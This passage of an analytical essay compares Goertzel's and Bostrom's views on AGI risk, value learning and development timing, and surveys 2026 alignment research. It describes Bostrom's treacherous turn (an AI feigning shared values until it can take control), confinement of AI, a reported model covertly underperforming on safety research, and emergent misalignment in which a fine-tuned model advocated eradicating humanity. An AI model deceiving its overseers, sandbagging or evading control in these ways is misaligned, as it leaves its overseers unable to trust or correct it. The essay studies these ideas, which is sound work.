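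The two positions are not flatly contradictory, because Goertzel objected to rule by a few humans, and a Nanny need not take orders from a few humans. But somebody has to build it and choose its ethics, and Tsegaye's question about who controls the few applies to those builders too. A Nanny that polices dangerous technology would presumably have to police AGI, including private copies of OpenCog, so development could stay fully open only until the Nanny was working. The Nanny is also supposed to be temporary, so it would have to keep the goal of stepping aside on time while holding enormous power, but Goertzel expected superintelligent AGIs to leave their original goals behind.

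He also suggested that something like a Nanny might emerge partly by accident from AI-powered *sousveillance*, in which ordinary people do the watching instead of the state. This fits his politics better, but nobody would have designed the compassion or the time limit that were meant to distinguish the Nanny from a police state.

### Precaution and proaction

These proposals reflect a general attitude to new technology that Goertzel took from the transhumanist philosopher Max More. More describes the precautionary principle as requiring society to protect the public once scientists find a plausible risk, and allowing it to relax that protection only when further findings support a more reassuring explanation. His own *proactionary principle* starts from the value of people's freedom to innovate. Under it, anyone who proposes a restriction should consider the restriction's harms, including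 lost opportunities, and should favour measures "proportionate to the probability and magnitude of impacts".

Goertzel illustrated his point with a "Joe Caveman" who warns his friends that farming could kill everybody. The caveman would probably have been right that it could, but humanity did not develop by being that cautious.

The analogy leaves out what worries Bostrom most about superintelligence, which is that it could kill everyone. If farming had ruined the first people to try it, others could have gone on hunting. Goertzel himself says earlier in the article that if 99 per cent of humanity dies, the remaining 1 per cent may recover, but nobody recovers from a loss of 100 per cent. More's proactionary principle also allows strict measures against a danger of that size, since it requires weighing magnitude as well as probability. Goertzel noticed that Bostrom might reply in this way.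 The principle does not settle the dispute, because someone who accepts it and thinks extinction fairly likely can still support tight control, though they would have to count the benefits they would delay.

### Personal, humanity-wide and cosmic goals

How large those benefits are depends on whose interests count. Goertzel distinguished three kinds of goal:

- personal goals, for oneself, one's family and one's friends
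- humanity-wide goals, for the present and future human race
- "Cosmist" goals, for the spread of values such as life, joy and growth through the universe, whether or not humans in their current form carry them

Goertzel also distinguished between what a person can do alone, what they can realistically influence others to do, and what they would do with power over all of humanity. Getting AGI in 2030 instead of 2300 could save his own life, but waiting until 2300 might matter little to humanity as a whole. He criticized Bostrom for considering mainly humanity-wide goals, and mainly from the position of someone who controls everybody.

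Goertzel used a table to compare combinations of goals and power, and for the case Bostrom had in mind, he came surprisingly close to Bostrom's view. He thought that someone with goals for all of humanity and power over everyone would probably do best to slow technology down overall. Slowing AGI alone would be best only if AGI is the greatest existential risk. Goertzel doubted that it is, and he denied that anyone has such power. Even Barack Obama, then US president, had struggled to close the Guantanamo prison.

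The charge about goals was somewhat overstated in 2015. As *Superintelligence 27* records, Bostrom had already pointed out in the book that people now alive have an interest in fast development, because advanced technology might save them from dying. But he did not make this the centre of his analysis until 2026.

Bostrom then asked when superintelligence should arrive if only existing people count. His simplest model compares launching it at once with never launching it. Without it, people live another 40 years on average. If the launch goes well, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch kills everyone with probability *x*, it raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, or when *x* is below about 97 per cent. This limit depends heavily on the medical gain, and would fall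 to 33 per cent if success extended the average remaining life only to 60 years.

A second model allows for waiting while researchers make AI safer. Let *p* be the risk of catastrophe from launching today, *r* the rate at which safety work reduces it, *m*₀ the present yearly death rate (1/40) and *m*₁ the rate after success (1/1,400). The best delay is

*t*\* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

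or zero if the expression in square brackets is 1 or less. Suppose that safety work cuts the risk by 10 per cent a year. With an initial risk of 50 per cent, the formula gives a wait of about nine years. With 20 per cent it gives about eight months, and with 5 per cent no wait at all. Waiting longer would cost more lives through ordinary deaths than it would save.

Bostrom then let the rate of safety progress vary, with the windfall arriving once AGI exists. For many settings, the best plan is then to reach AGI quickly and pause for months or a few years before full deployment, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also found that old, sick or poor people generally have reason to want an earlier launch than comfortable, healthy people do.

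This answers much of Goertzel's charge. Bostrom now considers the interests of particular living people in detail, and he agrees that more advanced AI could reduce other dangers. He also takes the practical limits on control more seriously, and acknowledges that his models assume a "knob" for the launch date that nobody has. He lists several ways a pause could go wrong, including work moving to less cooperative states, a shift to military projects and an enforcement system that turns totalitarian. Goertzel and Pitt had raised the first of these in 2012 as an objection to a ban.

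But Bostrom has not adopted Goertzel's outlook. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* ignores cosmic goals and gives future generations no weight. In a preface to the version he posted online, Bostrom says he set aside an analysis aimed at minimising existential risk and may never write it. The paper recommends no particular policy, but in *full speed ahead* Häggström read it as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

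Bostrom's preferred kind of pause, in which the leading developer uses its lead over rivals to take extra precautions, also conflicts with open source, because a developer that publishes everything has no lead. He finds this kind of pause relatively attractive because it needs no new enforcement regime and ends when a rival catches up.

### The forecasts in late 2026

In 2015 Goertzel thought it very unlikely that a UN-backed elite would build superintelligence. He pointed instead to the large companies Google, Baidu, Facebook and IBM. He was right that companies would lead. As of December 2026, the strongest public models come from Google and two companies that did not exist when he was writing, Anthropic and OpenAI.

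Goertzel expected human-level AGI in one to two decades, while the experts he cited put it on average around the middle of the century. His forecast covers 2025 to 2035, so it could still prove wrong, but it looks much better than theirs. AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Whether such systems already count as AGI depends on how strictly one interprets "the full range" of intellectual tasks.

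Goertzel was less accurate about what governments could do. He and Pitt thought it "remote and absurd" that a modern government would try to hold back the AI products of their day, and argued that officials could not draw a workable line between ordinary AI and the beginnings of AGI. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of a model at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice, although the executive order behind it disclaims any licensing requirement. Officials did not need a general test for AGI to act against two models from one company. They would find it much harder to withdraw code that thousands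 of people had already copied. However, Goertzel and Pitt mainly argued that a ban on AGI research was unworkable, and the United States has not imposed one.

Goertzel predicted that a broad, open effort would "work out better" than a secret one, which does not require the open effort to be ahead. The best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, are some months behind the best closed ones. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, leads the open-weight group on one independent index. A company that releases a finished model also differs from the network of volunteers, universities and start-ups that Goertzel hoped would take AGI development away from the corporations.

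But a gap of months leaves a cautious front-runner little time for the pause Bostrom favours before others can download something comparable. It also lets the people Goertzel worried about get strong models without building them.

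## Can an AI be taught human values?

Goertzel's optimism depends on whoever builds AGI being able to give it good values. In his review, he mostly attacks Bostrom's reasons for pessimism. He made his positive case separately, in a 2015 post on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) and in a 2016 article, *Infusing Advanced AGIs with Human-Like Value Systems*. He admits in the article that its two theses are "far from definitively proven", but he thought them more solid than Bostrom's and more relevant to the AGIs people will actually build.

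### Loosemore's argument

Goertzel started from *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014), a paper by the AI researcher Richard Loosemore. Loosemore argued that scenarios like Bostrom's examples of perverse instantiation are logically incoherent. In the scenario behind the paper's title, people tell an AI to maximise human pleasure, and it puts everyone on an intravenous drip of dopamine, a brain chemical linked to reward.

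In a Facebook discussion that Goertzel's post reproduces, Loosemore imagined programmers training an AI on harder and harder requests. It puts a red block on a green one, turns off the lights, writes a sonnet, and explains why "a spring day" would not scan in place of "a summer's day". For each task it has to work out what the programmer means. If it then took "happiness" to mean a dopamine drip, it would be ignoring everything it had learned about people's intentions. Loosemore asked why it would make that kind of mistake only once. An AI with this fault should also have made mistakes on earlier tasks, such as writing a sonnet when asked to stack blocks, and its builders would have noticed long before the AI became dangerous.

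This is a good argument against the idea that an AI would take instructions too literally. It does not cover an AI that understands exactly what people mean but has different goals, because that AI could stack the blocks correctly to serve those goals. Goertzel said he did not fully follow Loosemore's reasoning but shared the intuition, and he looked for a similar claim that was easier to defend.

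### The two theses

Goertzel's *Value Learning Thesis* concerns a system that grows from below human-level intelligence to human level. Its teachers must instil some variety of human values consistently and thoroughly, both in the abstract and through its dealings with people. It must also have little computing power beyond what it needs to do what they ask. He claims that such a system will very likely hold human values by the time it reaches human level, meaning it will act and judge in basic accordance with them. He meant this to apply to children as well as AGIs.

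Goertzel argued that for a learner with limited resources, pretending to have human values is much harder than having them. Yudkowsky had argued that human values are so complex that a random mind would be unlikely to share them. Goertzel replied that the same complexity makes them hard to fake. In his view, lies soon become complicated to maintain, and people who live in a foreign culture often sincerely adopt it. He also cited mirror neurons, which he thought let people simulate other minds with the machinery that runs their own. This would save effort and work best when the two minds share values.

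Pretending to hold human values may take less extra computing power than Goertzel thought. A pretender and a sincere learner both have to find out what people value. The pretender also needs a goal of its own and a reason to hide it, but "do what the teachers want while they are watching" is a short rule. Goertzel also considers only sincere learning and pretence. A learner might instead sincerely acquire values that fit all its lessons but differ from human values in situations the lessons never covered. Learning such values need not take more computing power than learning the right ones, so a shortage of computing power would not prevent this.

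The *Value Evolution Thesis* concerns what happens after an AGI reaches human-level intelligence. Goertzel considered an AGI that has human values and improves itself cautiously, studying each change beforehand and undoing the bad ones. It also accepts substrate independence, the idea that what matters in a mind is how it is organised, not what it is made of. He claimed that the range of minds this AGI might become would closely resemble the range that humans with the same values might become by upgrading their own brains with equal care. He expected both to end up far from present values, but this did not worry him because he thought today's values would look archaic in a thousand years even without AGI.

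The thesis gives little reassurance to people who want to stay as they are, since upgraded humans might treat them badly too. It also fits poorly with Goertzel's argument in the review that competition favours systems that build the strongest successors they can without trying to preserve themselves. An AGI that checks every change against its values would lose that competition.

### What Sotala gave up and what he kept

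The other person in the Facebook discussion was Kaj Sotala, who had written the 2012 draft arguing that even a well-meant AGI would mislearn human concepts. In October 2015 he replied to both Loosemore and Goertzel in *Maverick Nannies and Danger Theses*. He now agreed that the dopamine story was misleading. He also thought that *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, the paper from Yudkowsky's institute, had conflated two claims. The first, which he thought the paper supported, is that an AI can be dangerous merely because it is indifferent to some things people care about. The second, which he called the *Difficulty Thesis*, is that getting an AI to care about human values is so hard that people may fail even with strong precautions. He thought the paper did not support this second claim, and he was no longer prepared to defend it himself.

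Progress in machine learning had changed his mind. A learning algorithm trained only to judge whether English sentences were valid had also built an internal model of many of the world's regularities. If machines can learn complicated concepts this easily, the complexity of human values is a smaller obstacle than his 2012 draft assumed. He still held a *Weak Difficulty Thesis*, that human values are harder to learn and internalise than most other concepts, so an otherwise intelligent AI might internalise the wrong ones.

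To support the weak claim, Sotala proposed a *Degrees of Freedom Thesis*, which he described as basically the opposite of Goertzel's. An AI might learn human-like values and display them in testing, yet extend them at superhuman intelligence in ways that most people would reject. He gave several reasons why this might happen:

- People may rely on inborn information, such as emotional empathy, that an outside observer lacks. Sotala had spoken to someone very high on the psychopathy spectrum who believed until quite late in life that crying was just a strategy for winning sympathy. This person had nevertheless been socially successful and even charismatic.
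- Many people may behave decently only because others hold them to account. An AI could learn decency as a sensible policy for the weak and drop it on becoming powerful.
- Human needs shape human values. A commenter on Goertzel's post suggested that an AGI, which does not eat, might come to value cows' lives as highly as human lives much sooner than people who enjoy meat.

The first example directly challenges Goertzel. Sotala's acquaintance behaved acceptably for years while badly misunderstanding other people, and does not seem to have found the behavior too hard to keep up.

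Despite these difficulties, Sotala thought safe AI was possible, and that some of humanity's brightest minds would probably achieve it if they worked on the problem seriously and cautiously. His view of the odds had moved much closer to Goertzel's, but he did not accept Goertzel's reason for that view.

### A model of the disagreement

*Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence* (Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy, 2017) identifies three disagreements between Bostrom and Goertzel and uses them to calculate risk.

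One question is whether people can recognise an AI's bad values in time. In Bostrom's *treacherous turn*, a moderately intelligent AI realises that its values differ from its makers' and that they would reprogram it if they knew, so it pretends to share their values until it is strong enough to take control. Baum and colleagues called the alternative they found in Goertzel's work the *sordid stumble*, in which an AI with bad values reveals them through its behaviour before it can hide them.

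Bostrom and Goertzel also disagree about how hard it is to give an AI good values, and in the model Goertzel holds Sotala's weak thesis. They disagree too about whether an AI that starts with bad values might improve them by itself. Bostrom expects it to protect its existing goals. Goertzel suspects that nearly all superintelligences would converge on a few universal values such as "Joy, Growth and Choice", although he warns that these could take forms people would find abhorrent.

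In the model, catastrophe requires six conditions to hold, so its probability is the product of six probabilities. Baum and colleagues set three of these to 1 for convenience: the probabilities that such an AI is possible, that somebody creates one that improves itself, and that no other agent deters it. For each of the other three, they chose one value to represent each man's position, then weighted the positions by how plausible they found them.

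| What goes wrong | Bostrom's position | Goertzel's position | Weight on Bostrom | Weighted value | Total risk if this row's weights are swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Containment fails | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.51 | 0.29 |
| Humans fail to give the AI safe goals | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| The AI fails to give itself safe goals | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.905 | 0.15 |

The values in Bostrom's column multiply to 0.51 and those in Goertzel's to 0.10, while the weighted values give 0.25. Baum and colleagues, not Bostrom or Goertzel, supplied these numbers as illustrations. The podcast host Liron Shapira asked Goertzel for his own figure in 2026, in *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*. Goertzel said nobody had a rational way to estimate it and offered "π percent".

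The last column shows how much each disagreement matters. The treacherous turn matters least, because Baum and colleagues let it change the chance of containment failure by only 0.1, reasoning that containment also depends on other things, such as the speed of takeoff. Each of the other two disagreements moves the total by about 0.1. The Value Learning Thesis is relevant to the first two rows. If the third row keeps its weighted value, the total is 0.18 if Goertzel is entirely right about both and 0.49 if Bostrom is.

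The model is too favourable to Goertzel's universal values. They can rescue an AI that starts out bad, but they could equally draw a good AI towards something people would hate. Baum and colleagues mention this possibility, but their formula has no term for it. They also warn that Bostrom and Goertzel could both be wrong, and that 0.25 is probably too high, perhaps by orders of magnitude, because it isn't certain that anyone will create a self-improving AI.

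They then applied the model to confinement, or restricting an AI's contact with the outside world. Isolation lowers the probability that containment fails, but it may also raise the probability that the AI doesn't learn human values from people. It reduces the total risk only if it lowers the first probability by a larger factor than it raises the second.

The figures help to explain why Bostrom was drawn to an isolated project and Goertzel to an open one. The chance of failing to instil safe goals is already 0.9 in Bostrom's column, so isolation could raise it by at most 0.1. Even if it rose to 1, isolation would reduce the combined risk as long as it cut the chance of containment failure from 0.6 to below 0.54. In Goertzel's column, the chance of failing to instil safe goals is only 0.4, so isolation could raise it much more. If it rose to 1, the chance of containment failure would have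 to fall from 0.5 to below 0.2 to compensate.

Baum and colleagues suggested giving a confined AI a large record of human decisions and ethical reflection. This looks more practical now, because language models learn a great deal from stored text. But under Goertzel's thesis, an AI needs experience with people in real situations. Isolation would also keep it off the internet, and Goertzel told Shapira that his latest experimental agents are interesting partly because they can fetch what they need from there.

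### Evidence from language models

Baum and colleagues gave the treacherous turn a weight of only 0.1, partly because the AIs of 2017 were "nowhere near capable of outwitting humans with a web of lies". In November 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research without saying so (*Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*). That premise is now out of date, although hiding poor work is much easier than hiding a whole set of values through years of testing.

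*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether what a language model reads about AI affects how it behaves. The researchers trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. For one model, about 1 per cent of the training text was invented documents in which AIs behave well when the stakes are high. Each model was then given descriptions of situations and chose between a good action and a bad but tempting one, such as avoiding shutdown. The model trained on ordinary text chose the bad action 45 per cent of the time, and the one trained with the extra documents did so 9 per cent of the time. On questions for which the researchers had written no documents, the rates were 40 and 6 per cent. A gap remained after both models went through the same later training in helpfulness and safety. When the prompt also told them to be helpful, honest and harmless, the rates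 were 34 and 9 per cent.

This supports Goertzel's belief that early teaching matters. But a multiple-choice test shows only that a model has learned which answer a good AI would give, not what the model would do if nobody could hold it to account, which was Sotala's worry. One result also doesn't fit a simple picture of upbringing, since a model trained on extra documents about badly behaved AIs behaved better after the later training than the ordinary model did.

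Teaching an AI one thing can also change its behaviour elsewhere in unwanted ways. Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) OpenAI's GPT-4o on nothing but insecure computer code. It then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, and even advocated eradicating humanity. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues measured it by fine-tuning eight open-weight models on thirteen narrow datasets and testing for eight kinds of bad behaviour outside the subject of the training. If a model shows a behaviour at rate *r* before training and *r*′ afterwards, its score is (*r*′ − *r*) / (1 − *r*), so 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible result. Average scores ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relation to size. Deception increased in every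 model, though only by 0.005 in the Qwen model, whose unusual design may have weakened the training's effect. Models trained on the same prompts with good answers hardly changed.

Training a model to behave well in one area can also improve its behavior in others. In *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) taught a small model, previously trained only to be helpful, to respond well to one kind of harmful request, either for harassment or for illegal acts. The model also became safer in categories that the researchers had removed from the training data.

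None of this refutes the Value Learning Thesis, because training a model on insecure code is not consistent teaching. It does show how heavily the thesis depends on consistency, since a narrow set of bad examples can alter behaviour across many subjects. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that a small number of correct examples, even from a different field, was enough to suppress the resulting misalignment. Such misalignment may also be predictable. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found that models gave worse answers to questions that lay closer to the bad training data in the original model's internal representation, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and bad behaviour. If such measurements hold up in stronger systems, builders could find some of Sotala's degrees of freedom before they cause harm.

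*Utility Engineering* (2025) gives some evidence that more capable models become more like the consistent goal-pursuers that Bostrom describes. It tested for circular preferences, in which a model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z*, and *z* to *x*. These became rarer as models grew, falling below 1 per cent in the largest.

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked models the same questions at least 30 times and split the errors into bias (the same mistake every time) and variance (different mistakes on different attempts). The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of error that came from variance. In one model family, larger models were more consistent on easy questions but tended to be less consistent on the hardest. Hägele and colleagues therefore expect failures of advanced AI to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of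 a wrong goal.

The two findings are compatible, because a system can have orderly preferences and still act on them erratically in a long task. Hägele and colleagues give some support to Goertzel's view that real minds are poor maximisers, but erratic behaviour is also a problem for value learning. In one example, Anthropic's Sonnet 4 answered a question about being disconnected differently almost every time, so it is hard to say that it held a settled value on the matter. The tasks they studied were also ones where training aimed at the right target. They worry that when training aims at the wrong target, consistent pursuit of it would come to outweigh erratic behaviour as models improve.

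### Goertzel's later replies

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. Goertzel replied in *Why "Everyone Dies" Gets AGI All Wrong*, acknowledging that he reached largely the same conclusion as in his 2010 post. He again objected to the argument from random minds and to concluding that a catastrophe is almost certain because it is possible.

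His use of language models as evidence was new. He wrote that they show "that intelligence and values aren't orthogonal", and that people's ability to influence them through training "hints that value learning is tractable". The claim about value learning is reasonable, and the results of Tice and colleagues support it. But the evidence counts against his claim about orthogonality. If training can make the same model behave well or badly while its abilities stay much the same, then Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is right that intelligence does not determine values. In six of the eight models that Domingues and colleagues tested, average scores on ability tests moved by no more than 1.7 percentage points.

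Goertzel also denies that larger language models will become AGI. He is building a different kind of system, Hyperon, which he hopes will be capable of self-understanding and moral agency. Evidence from language models is therefore less relevant to his plan than to the systems companies now sell.

Goertzel was more open about the gaps in his case when he debated Shapira in 2026. He compared alignment to raising children and thought it no harder than other major feats of engineering. But he had tried and failed to convince himself that a superintelligence that starts out "kind of nasty" would become compassionate. He believed he had good mathematical arguments that a compassionate superintelligence would keep its goals as it modified itself. He had no such proof for an AGI that had only just reached human level, because it would be less able to predict the effects of its own changes. The Value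 Learning Thesis stops at that level, and his argument then depends on the Value Evolution Thesis.

Goertzel's team has already encountered a small version of the problem. One of its experimental agents, OmegaClaw, can rewrite its own code and has sometimes misread what its users wanted or disabled itself. The team now has it test changes on a copy first.
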